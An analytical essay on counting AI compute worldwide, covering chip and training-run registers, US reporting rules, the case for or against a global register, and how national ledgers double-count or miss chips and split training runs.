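# Counting AI compute worldwide: national ledgers, training-run registers and the case for a global total

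## What a register of AI compute would record

A register of AI compute would record the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the large calculations those processors carry out. "Compute" means computing power, either the capacity of the machines or the amount of work they do. Researchers began proposing such registers in 2023, mainly so that governments could learn who can build the most capable models and who is building them. Most proposals would have each country keep its own register, though a few would have a single one for the world.

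### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The usual unit for comparing them is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia has since sold faster chips, but researchers still convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total speed.

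A large model can't be trained on one chip because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, don't fit in a single chip's memory. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how developers usually split the parameters across many chips, which work out every adjustment together. Chips joined in this way form a cluster. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues use the word for any compute that works as a single system, even across several places, though in practice developers keep the chips close together because distance slows the traffic between them. They estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Clusters of that size are hard to hide, which is much of the reason people interested in governing AI turned to hardware. Inspectors can also count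 chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips.

A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters. Its size is the total number of arithmetic steps, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in a similar-looking unit, FLOP/s, or operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Comparing a list of chips, which gives a total in FLOP/s, with a list of training runs, which gives a total in FLOP, requires knowing how long the chips ran and what fraction of their peak speed they reached.

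### From chips to operations

The conversion is a multiplication:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be calculated as C = N × L × H × U, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the work achieves. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the same formula. The formula includes utilisation because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Where a developer has published no utilisation figure, the guide suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The measured values it collects for large models range from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

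Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 American executive order required a report, and suppose that the developer wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. With utilisation at 40%, the number of chips is

N = 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 29,000.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the same run takes about 39,000 chips, and a developer who wants the model in 50 days needs about 58,500 at the original 40%. So a regulator who knows that a company holds 29,000 H100s knows that it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, but not whether it did. The company may have used the chips to answer customers' queries, which accounts for a large share of AI computing. In figures that Sastry and colleagues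 cite, Google reported that running models, rather than training them, took 60% of the energy for its machine-learning work from 2019 to 2021.

### Why regulators count operations

Regulators count operations as a rough indicator of how much harm a model could do. Researchers have observed that a model's prediction errors shrink fairly smoothly as its developer uses more compute in training, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities, which tend to give them more ways to do harm.

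Training compute is an attractive measure because it is available before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate it before a run begins, and have to, because runs of this size need careful budgeting. A company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A high threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of 10^26 FLOP at around $70 million, based on rental prices they call optimistic.

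Training compute is a poor measure of danger, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Compute correlates with error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but all three correlations are loose. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute each year, and improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as five to twenty times the original compute. The executive order reflected compute's weakness as a measure of danger in one field, setting a threshold of only 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine what a developer must do about them.

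In a 2024 critique that Heim and Koessler were partly answering, Sara Hooker doubted that compute tracks risk well enough and expected fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly. If Hooker is right, the case for listing training runs is considerably weaker. The case for listing chips is less affected, because a government may want to know where the chips are for other reasons, such as enforcing its export controls.

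### Chips, runs and models are three different lists

People often use the term "AI registry" without specifying what it would record. Suppose a developer rents 29,000 H100s from a cloud company, uses them for 100 days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and releases the model two months later.

A chip register records which chips exist on a given date, who owns them and where they are. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, by an employee of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, sketched how one might work. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world can make advanced chips, and manufacturers already mark these chips with unique numbers. The keeper of the register would store each number with the owner's name, update the entry at every sale, and note when a chip broke or went out of service. A government could then work out who has the capacity to train a model of a given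 size, but not who is using that capacity. This is a large gap because, as Sastry and colleagues note, most AI development takes place on rented chips. If a developer trained a model on 29,000 chips rented from a cloud company, the register would list them all under the cloud company's name before, during and after the run, and the developer would not appear.

A training-run register would have a single entry for a run of 10^26 FLOP, giving the developer's name, the amount of compute, the dates and the place. It records a flow, the work done over a period. It also shows who is training a large model, perhaps before the run has finished or even started. Its weakness is that it depends on developers to declare their runs.

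A register of finished models would not record a model until its developer was ready to release it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register a model before deploying it to the public, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Each entry would cover the model's size, training compute and data, a general description of the hardware, the developer's security measures and the results of any safety tests. The register would show who is responsible for a model in use and what its developer knows about it. It would omit any model that a company kept for its own staff, however much compute went into it.

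The lists of chips and of runs are more useful together, because the number of chips limits how much computation can be done. Suppose a country's chip register lists a million H100s. At 40% utilisation they can perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If developers declare runs totalling 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, nine-tenths of the capacity was used for something else. *OHGOOD: a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for an organisation to track AI chips, similarly draws on Shavit to argue that without a directory of chip owners, an inspector cannot be confident that a developer has reported all its training. Comparing two independent records of the same thing in this way is called reconciliation, and here it gives only a loose check. The remaining nine-tenths would mostly be used to serve users, with some for experiments and runs below the threshold, and an undeclared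 run of 10^26 FLOP would fit into it about 27 times over. Narrowing the gap would require information about how customers use the chips, which only the cloud companies and the customers have.

### Where the idea came from

Shavit's paper of March 2023 set out one of the first detailed schemes. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and an inspector would later check the snapshots against the run the developer had declared. The Asterisk article described a simpler version for a general audience, with a chip registry and advance registration of large runs, both probably run by the same body. It described a government agency as the most likely choice but allowed for an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog.

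*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed that national governments each run their own registry and require developers of the largest models to disclose, in confidence, the models' size, training methods, data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. Most of the enforcement would come from the ban on use, since customers would ask for proof of registration.

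The United States acted earlier and more broadly. Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. It also required anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, equivalent to roughly 101,000 H100s, to report its existence, location and total computing power. The cluster of 29,000 in the example above would have been well below that threshold, so the developer would have had to report the training run, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the machines. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

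The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. That September, it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

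The international version dates from February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described a ledger of AI chips to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, with audits to catch missing chips. The paper offered the registry as one of a dozen illustrative mechanisms and said that its 19 authors disagreed about which of them, if any, were desirable, though press coverage such as The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) presented it as a recommendation. The paper also asked how an oppressive government might misuse such a list and whether small owners could be exempt. Later writers have gone further, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chip factories report their output and sales to an international body with its own inspectors. Governments have not adopted these proposals. In March 2026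 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Such a licensing system might have produced something close to a world list of new chips as a by-product.

That leaves national lists, existing or proposed, which each country will draw up in its own way. The American rule of 2024 would have covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Another government might list whatever stands in data centres on its soil. A developer in one country can rent chips in a second from a company based in a third, and all three governments could keep careful records and still not know how much compute the developer has used in total, or how much exists worldwide. This gap may matter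 very little to a government that only wants to inspect its own developers, but it matters much more to one that wants to know what share of the world's compute a rival controls, or whether anyone has trained a model above an agreed limit.

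## Whether counting compute needs a global body

If national registers can't show a developer's total compute, or the world's, the obvious remedy is an international body that can. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some drawbacks of international coordination: it limits national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try different rules, and can mean long negotiations between governments that want different things. Anyone who proposes a global register should therefore show that counting compute requires one.

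The usual test is subsidiarity, the principle that a task should go to a higher level of government only when lower levels cannot do it well enough. The Treaty on European Union applies this principle wherever the Union shares powers with its members, and also requires that the higher level be able to do the job better. National registers may fail to produce a usable world total, but a global register might also fail if the countries with the most to hide stayed out of it.

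### Sums, weakest links and best shots

An accurate, published figure for the world's compute would be a public good, because anyone could use it without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the idea to AI safety and describe the usual problem with such goods. Each country benefits from the others' efforts even if it makes none, so all are tempted to free-ride, and together they do too little. A register that only its contributors could read would instead be a "club good", and a country would have to contribute to use it.

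How strong the temptation is depends on how the contributions combine. If x_i is the contribution of country i, and X is the amount of the good that everybody ends up with, the three classic cases are:

- sum: X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n
- weakest link: X = min(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)
- best shot: X = max(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

Jack Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls a rule of this kind a social composition function. The rule for greenhouse gas cuts is a sum. The standard example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each citizen maintains the dike on their own land and the sea comes in over the lowest one. The search for a vaccine is a best shot, because one laboratory's success is enough.

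On the island, nobody gains by leaving the work to the neighbours, because a neighbour's high dike can't make up for one's own low one. With the vaccine, everyone would like someone else to pay. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute in turn and found, as the theory predicts, that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

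The world's compute looks like a plain sum, and the chips do add up. But what a country contributes to the count is its record-keeping, which combines differently. Suppose country i has k_i chips and records a share c_i of them. The chips missing from the combined register are then

M = (1 − c_1)k_1 + (1 − c_2)k_2 + … + (1 − c_n)k_n.

In a hypothetical world with ten million H100-equivalents, country A has six million, B has three million and C has one million. A and B record 98% of theirs and C records half, so 680,000 chips go unrecorded. Of those, 500,000 are in C, which has only a tenth of the total. A could perfect its records at great expense and close the gap by just 120,000. The unrecorded chips in C are enough for 17 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, if each run takes 29,000 chips for 100 days as before.

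The error in a global total comes mostly from the countries with the worst coverage, provided they have a fair number of chips. A country with no records and 500 chips adds little error. Economists call goods like this "weaker-link" goods, because they depend most, but not entirely, on the weakest contributions. The total depends even more on the worst-covered countries once owners can choose where to put their chips. If being on the register brings inspections or limits on training, an owner who dislikes them will build the next data centre in a country with poor records, and that country's stock will grow. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, describes states investing heavily in their own computing infrastructure, which increases the number of countries where poor records could distort the total.

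The experiments make a complete global count look somewhat easier to achieve than it is. Every islander wants to stay dry, so the owner of the lowest dike has a good reason to raise it. But a country that conceals a military cluster, or earns money from customers who value discretion, benefits from a gap in the count. Public-good theory explains why countries neglect a count they would all like to have, but it is much less useful for understanding countries that would prefer the count to fail.

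A single observer might also be able to do most of the counting, which would make the count a best shot. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and concludes that a verification system would need the agreement of relatively few players. Anyone with the sales records of a few companies could estimate the world's stock without most governments' help. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they will supply a public good whatever others do. The United States, home to Nvidia, is the obvious candidate.

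I doubt that other governments would be content with this for long.

The observer could keep the estimate secret, or publish it only when convenient, and rivals could not check it. Sales records also show where a chip first went, which may not be where it is now. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may provoke one another into racing, which undoes some of the good they supply.

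### Two compute questions with different ratings

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, take up the question of what needs international treatment one policy area at a time. They use four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- cross-border externalities, where what happens in one country affects people in another
- regulatory arbitrage, where firms relocate to escape stricter rules
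- uneven governance capacity, where some states lack the means to regulate well
- interoperability, where incompatible national rules split markets or weaken safety measures

Five of the nine areas assessed show strong benefits from international treatment: oversight of compute providers (companies that rent out computing capacity), content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner institutes, concludes that the lower-rated areas should stay with national governments or get a lighter form of cooperation.

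Two of the nine areas concern compute, and the conclusions about them are opposite. The four factors suggest why. A customer can move a job from a provider in one country to a provider in another without moving any machines, so arbitrage is easy. The finished model may do harm in countries that had no part in its training. Capacity is also uneven. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI computing capacity on their territory are better placed to impose rules through it, and many states have little or none. A provider with data centres in a dozen countries would prefer a single form to a separate one for each country.

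The factors conflict in the case of chip distribution. Its effects also cross borders, but a few countries control the supply. They can restrict exports without anyone's permission, and would lose influence by sharing the decision. Importers want more chips, while exporters with security worries want some importers to have fewer. Common forms and shared expertise do little to settle this disagreement.

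This is only a modest argument against a global chip register. Distribution concerns who should get the chips, while a register records who has them, so governments that disagree bitterly about distribution might still find the same register useful. The ratings are also broad judgments about whole policy areas, and a single area can include one task that nations handle well and another that they can't do at all.

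### Linking, adding and balancing records

Suppose a developer trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of it in each of three countries. Each national register shows 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26. A world total wouldn't help, because it would be the same if three unrelated companies had done the work. Somebody has to notice that the three entries concern the same customer and model, and link them.

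Cloud companies already have the raw data for counting compute because they bill by the chip-hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Identifying the developer is harder, since one developer can rent through subsidiaries with different names. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks do.

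National registers could then exchange fairly short lists. If each one shared the names of customers who had used 10^25 FLOP or more in that country, a developer would have to spread a 10^26 FLOP training run over at least eleven countries to stay off every list.

Counting compute worldwide does not strictly require a global body, but it is cumbersome without one. If n national registers deal with each other directly, they need n(n − 1)/2 separate links (3 for three countries, 45 for ten and 435 for thirty). With a shared exchange, thirty countries would need only thirty links. A common format would also save much of the trouble. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) makes the general case for shared technical protocols between differing legal systems, but warns that they will shut out firms from poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to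 adopt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise treats harmonised national regimes as a way to ensure that governments notice any secret run. A shared exchange would still lack data from any country that did not join.

Calculating a country's share, however, requires a global total, which even a good national ledger cannot provide on its own. In the imaginary world above, country A has six of the ten million chips, a share of 60%. If C turns out to have 2.5 million chips instead of one million, A's share drops to 52%, although A's own records have not changed. The national figures must also use the same units, dates and rules for deciding which country a chip belongs to.

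Caps are less straightforward. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023, including one for a global compute cap. The phrase could mean a limit on the size of any single training run, wherever it takes place. Checking such a limit requires linked records with good coverage, but not a world total. The phrase could also mean a limit on all the compute that a country, or the world, may have. Checking that would require totals good enough to withstand a dispute between governments.

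Governments would also have reasons to misreport. Each would gain by overstating its stock during negotiations over quotas based on existing stocks, and by understating it once the quotas took effect. The UN brief makes the related point that self-reporting by developers doesn't replace outside verification. An error of 10% is acceptable in an economist's rough estimate of national shares, but it is too large for judging whether a government has exceeded its quota by 5%.

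Finding undeclared chips calls for a third operation, a balance of production against holdings. For a single country, counting from the start of production,

missing = produced + imported − exported − scrapped − declared.

Add this up over all countries and the trade terms cancel, because every export is another country's import:

missing = produced − scrapped − declared.

The world balance therefore needs no trade statistics, which smuggling distorts. This seems to me the strongest technical reason to do at least one calculation globally.

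 A national balance can look perfectly sound while chips leave the country under a false description.

The method is limited by errors in the production figure. If factories have made 12 million chips, owners have scrapped one million and the registers list 10.5 million, half a million are missing. But a 3% error in the production figure comes to 360,000 chips, which could explain most of the gap. A cluster of 29,000 chips is about a quarter of one per cent of production, too small to detect with an error of that size.

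Serial numbers would make the check much more precise. An inspector could compare a factory's list with the owners' lists to find individual chips that appear on only one, and each missing chip would have a last known buyer. A University of Cambridge article on the ledger that Sastry and colleagues described mentions the danger of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". Filing off a chip's number wouldn't remove it from the factory's list, so an inspector could still see that it was missing. A chip that the factory never reported would go undetected. The balance therefore depends on honest figures from a few manufacturers and on declarations from every country with a significant stock.

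### Collecting numbers and deciding what to do about them

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, distinguishes three uses of compute in governance: seeing who is developing and using AI, steering resources towards preferred purposes, and enforcing rules. A register by itself provides only the first. An article in Lawfare notes that governments may want to track the production and distribution of compute just to see how fast AI is progressing and in what direction. The *OHGOOD* proposal fits this role, since its international non-profit body would leave decisions to others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes much further, calling for an international consensus on the coordinated management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips, partly to prevent a few actors from monopolising them.

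Subsidiarity applies differently to collecting compute figures globally and to making decisions about compute globally. The argument for collecting some figures globally is that no single country's records contain the total. Global decision-making needs the additional argument that national decisions turn out badly even when governments have the figures. A government could consistently support global collection while rejecting global decision-making.

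Sceptics can answer that the separation won't last. Once a list exists, governments will want to act on it, and some will have supported it for that reason. A list of data centres with their addresses would interest thieves and military planners. Even the choice of which processors count as AI chips favours some parties over others. A global body could publish national totals and leave the addresses with national authorities. That would ease the security worry but make the totals harder for outsiders to check.

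Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggest an arrangement between the two, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met minimum standards, and other states could refuse to export specialised hardware to countries that failed. Applied to counting, this would let countries keep their own ledgers but have outside auditors examine them. Country C, whose records are the weakest, would have to improve them to go on buying chips. The arrangement would also bring back the global decision-making that a register alone avoids, because someone would have to rule that C had failed, and the penalty would be severe.

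### One centre or many

The dispute over centralising AI governance is older than the proposals for compute registers. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and prefer a "network of networks" of governments, standards bodies, safety institutes and expert groups. If one part stalls, others can continue, and several approaches can be tried at once until it's clear which work. Their main example is a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 adopted in 2023. The OECD then developed a system for companies to report on how they follow the code, and dozens of other governments joined a group supporting it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) similarly argues that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI governance, and that finance,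 climate and food safety also have no single controller.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) take a more balanced view in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* Drawing on the history of other international institutions, they find that a central body has more influence over states and spares poorer countries the expense of attending many separate forums. It can also prevent conflicts between policies. One such conflict arose under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer but long encouraged replacing ozone-depleting substances with hydrofluorocarbons, a group of potent greenhouse gases.

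But central institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A central body can also be fragile, because lobbyists need to capture only one institution and a conspicuous failure may discredit later, better attempts.

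Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which strict obligations keep countries out and wide membership tends to require weak ones. This is especially awkward for a count, because a safety standard can do some good even if only twenty countries adopt it, but a world total has to include the United States and China. A global register would probably have to put broad membership first and accept weak obligations, at least to begin with, and so its checks would be weak too. Cihon and colleagues mention large-scale compute as a possible remit for a central body but take no position on it. Their firmest warning is that a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork, because it would stand in the way of something better.

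Much of the case for networks concerns making rules, and it applies poorly to counting. Having two bodies with different safety tests gives two chances of finding a good test, but if the bodies define an AI chip differently, their figures can't safely be added together. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours several overlapping institutions, concedes that they can produce "incoherence, gaps, and redundancy". In a count, gaps mean missing chips, and redundancy can mean chips counted twice. The paper also concedes that countries may choose whichever forum suits them, which here would mean the register with the most lenient definitions.

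The one use of redundancy in counting is reconciliation, such as checking a factory's sales against the buyers' declarations. This works only if both records describe the chips in the same way.

Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model. It has no central government, but a single non-profit organisation, ICANN, manages the system of domain names and numbers, because the network can't function if two sites have the same address. A largely decentralised system can therefore include one narrow central list. In one respect, though, the comparison makes a chip register look easier than it would be: website owners want to be listed so that people can find their sites, while owners of undeclared chips want to stay off the register.

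Separate national registers might still grow into a more unified system without anyone designing a central body. Cihon and colleagues recommend watching for this, and note that scattered trade agreements eventually came together in the World Trade Organization. That took decades, and over a similar period nearly every chip on the first registers would be scrapped.

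## How national ledgers count the same compute twice or miss it

Before separate national registers could grow into one system, someone would have to add them up, and the sum could be wrong even if every entry were true. Two governments may list the same chip, and some chips may be on no list at all. So

world total = sum of national entries − overlaps + what nobody recorded.

A chip that appears in m ledgers adds m to the sum, so m − 1 of those entries are overlaps. Chips that appear in no ledger are counted in the last term. The identity also holds for training runs, with FLOP counted instead of chips.

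Errors in the two correction terms, for duplicates and for omissions, can cancel out. Suppose that the world's ledgers list ten million chips, but two million of the entries are duplicates and another two million chips are on no ledger (these figures are invented, as are the lettered countries and their figures in this section). The ledgers' sum then equals the true total of ten million, although a fifth of the world's chips are unrecorded. An independent estimate of the total would not expose the errors, because comparing it with the sum shows only the difference between them.

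Double counting weakens the check of production against declarations. If 400,000 of the declarations in the earlier example were duplicates, the number of missing chips would be 900,000, not half a million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats supply-chain tracking as a way to verify that mandatory reports have captured all the relevant compute, but that works only after duplicates are removed. The amount of unrecorded compute may also be large at first, since millions of AI chips are already in use and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports no known central tracking of them.

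### Three claims on one chip

A ledger can assign a chip to the country where it stands (the location basis), to its owner's country (the ownership basis) or to the country of whoever runs work on it (the use basis). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, and that the users' government may assert a claim as well. The paper examines 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment, so an American ledger that included American companies' projects abroad would overlap heavily with the host countries' ledgers. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, so a ledger that relied on public information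 about operators would also miss a good deal of compute.

The sum of national ledgers can be wrong even if every government reports honestly and makes no mistakes. Suppose a firm from country X owns 100,000 chips in country Y and rents them all to a firm from country Z. If X counts by ownership, Y by location and Z by use, each country lists all the chips and the sum is 300,000. If X counts by location while Y and Z count by ownership, the sum is zero, because the chips are not in X and no firm from Y or Z owns them.

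With three rules open to each of three countries, there are 27 possible combinations:

| Ledgers that list the chips | Combinations of rules | Sum of the ledgers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| One | 12 | 100,000 |
| Two | 6 | 200,000 |
| Three | 1 | 300,000 |

The sum is right in 12 of the 27, and the countries share a rule in only three of those 12. The average over all 27 happens to be exactly 100,000, so the errors might cancel over many chips and many countries if governments chose their rules at random. But governments negotiating over quotas would all favour broad rules at first and narrow ones later, for the reasons given earlier, so the errors would tend to go in the same direction.

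If all three countries use the same rule, the total is correct whichever rule they choose, but each country's share depends on the choice. The 100,000 chips count as Y's by location, X's by ownership and Z's by use. An inspector needs to know where the chips are. A regulator who wants to give a cloud company an order needs to know who owns them, and anyone asking who could train a large model needs to know who is renting them. None of them can rely on a figure for "national compute" that doesn't state which rule it uses.

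Private researchers already count compute separately by owner, user and location. In its estimates of chip ownership, Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company and leaves location out. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the compute that leading developers rent or use. Adding the two sets of figures would count the chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon twice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares countries by where the machines are, but warns that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

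Counting on a single basis can still produce duplicates unless the definition is precise. Some cloud companies rent chips from smaller ones and rent them out again, so a use-based ledger must specify whether it counts the first tenant or the last. Joint ventures raise the same problem for an ownership-based ledger.

Timing can also cause omissions and double counting, because chips can be installed weeks or months after delivery. Suppose the exporting country removes chips from its ledger when they are shipped and the importing country adds them when they start running. If three million chips cross borders each year and the gap averages two months, half a million are on neither ledger on any given day. If the exporter instead keeps chips listed until they start running and the importer adds them on shipment, the same half million are counted twice.

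### One training run in two countries

Registers of training runs can also miss compute because they only record runs that reach a threshold. In the earlier example, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP was split among three countries and stayed below the threshold of 10^26 in each. The same can happen with two countries. If 7 × 10^25 FLOP take place in country A and 5 × 10^25 in country B, and both count by location, neither country records the run.

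If each country instead records the whole of any run that took place partly within its borders, both enter 1.2 × 10^26 and the sum is 2.4 × 10^26, twice the true figure. If the threshold is lowered to 10^25 and each country enters only its own part, the sum is correct at 1.2 × 10^26, but the combined list shows two medium-sized runs instead of one large one. Each entry therefore needs two numbers, the size of the whole run to compare with the threshold and the country's own part to add to the total.

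A developer may split a run for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips in one place, or to avoid having to report it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, borrows the financial term "structuring" for deliberate splitting. It argues that a well-placed threshold makes this hard. A substantially better model usually takes about ten times the compute of its predecessor, so if the threshold sits just above today's largest models, an evader would need more than ten providers. The argument is persuasive for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would need at least eleven pieces to keep each below 10^26, but a run of 1.2 × 10^26 would need only two. If chips are plentiful, the pieces can be very small. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a model from the research organisation RAND in which the training of the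 language model BLOOM, 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could pass as 58 runs of 10^22.

*Governing Through the Cloud* also recommends that providers record the speed at which a customer can compute, as well as the total. Suppose the developer rents 29,000 H100s in A for 70 days and then the same number in B for 50. Each cluster can perform about 10^24 FLOP a day, enough to reach the threshold in 100 days. Neither country's total is reportable, but a rule based on speed would flag the developer in both. It would also flag customers who use such clusters only to run finished models, so the regulator would have to follow up many harmless cases.

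Where the developer owns the data centre, the regulator may have to rely on the developer's account of what counts as one run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who says that 80% of its compute serves users and 20% goes to training, while using the whole facility for a single large run. A developer could also describe successive stages of one run as several unrelated runs, which would leave the ledger's total correct but make its count of large runs wrong.

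### Compute inherited from earlier models

Developers often start from an existing model and train it further. Suppose a firm trains a base model with 10^26 FLOP, and three firms in three other countries each adapt it with another 10^25. If their regulators want each entry to reflect all the compute behind the finished model, the entries look like this, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Executed for this model | Inherited from the base | Ledger entry |
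|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Derivative 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Derivative 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Derivative 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Sum | 13 | 30 | 43 |

The ledgers sum to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the chips performed only 1.3 × 10^26. In general, k derivatives of a base model that took B operations to train inflate the sum by k × B. A base model of this size with a hundred registered derivatives would inflate it by 10^28 FLOP.

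The entries still make sense for their original purpose. A derivative usually keeps most of the base model's abilities, so a regulator who looked only at the last 10^25 operations would badly underestimate it. Cumulative training compute, which includes the inherited part, can therefore be the right figure to compare with a threshold (the European Union has a rule on inherited weights), but a world total that used it would count the inherited part more than once.

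*SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark about the laws that relate compute to model performance, deals with a small version of this problem. One training run can leave several saved versions of a model, each with a record of the compute used so far. To total the compute behind its data, the benchmark adds the largest recorded figure from each run, so each run counts once. This works when each version continues from the one before. Applied to the family above, it would give 1.1 × 10^26, because the three derivatives branch off separately and the largest figure includes only one of them. The only safe method for branching families is to add the compute executed in each step.

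A rule designed for thresholds can also make the total depend on who did the work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count all the compute they use on the way to the final system, including the training of any "teacher" model used for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It would exempt open models that a developer obtains for free, partly because records of how such models were made are often inconsistent. Suppose the base model in the table is a free download from an unrelated firm. Each derivative is then entered as 10^25, and the sum is 1.3 × 10^26, which is correct. If the base model's own developer makes the three derivatives, the sum goes back up to 4.3 × 10^26, although the amount of computation is the same.

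A split run can be hard to distinguish from an inherited model. When the developer moves from A to B in the earlier example, the work in B starts from a model that took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to produce. If that model counts as a finished base, the second part becomes a derivative with a cumulative figure of 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. If a separate firm in A publishes the base for anyone to download, the exemption applies and the entry in B drops to 5 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues anticipate this by treating firms in a formal partnership as one developer and suggesting that regulators might still count open material that the same developer released shortly before, for instance within six months. Two firms with only an informal understanding could still use the exemption.

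### Repairing the sum

The simplest way to avoid miscounting the 100,000 chips is for X, Y and Z to count on the same basis. This requires a shared definition, but no central body has to see their ledger entries. However, if all three count by location and Y keeps no ledger, the chips drop out of the total, even though X could find out what its firm owns and Z what its firm rents.

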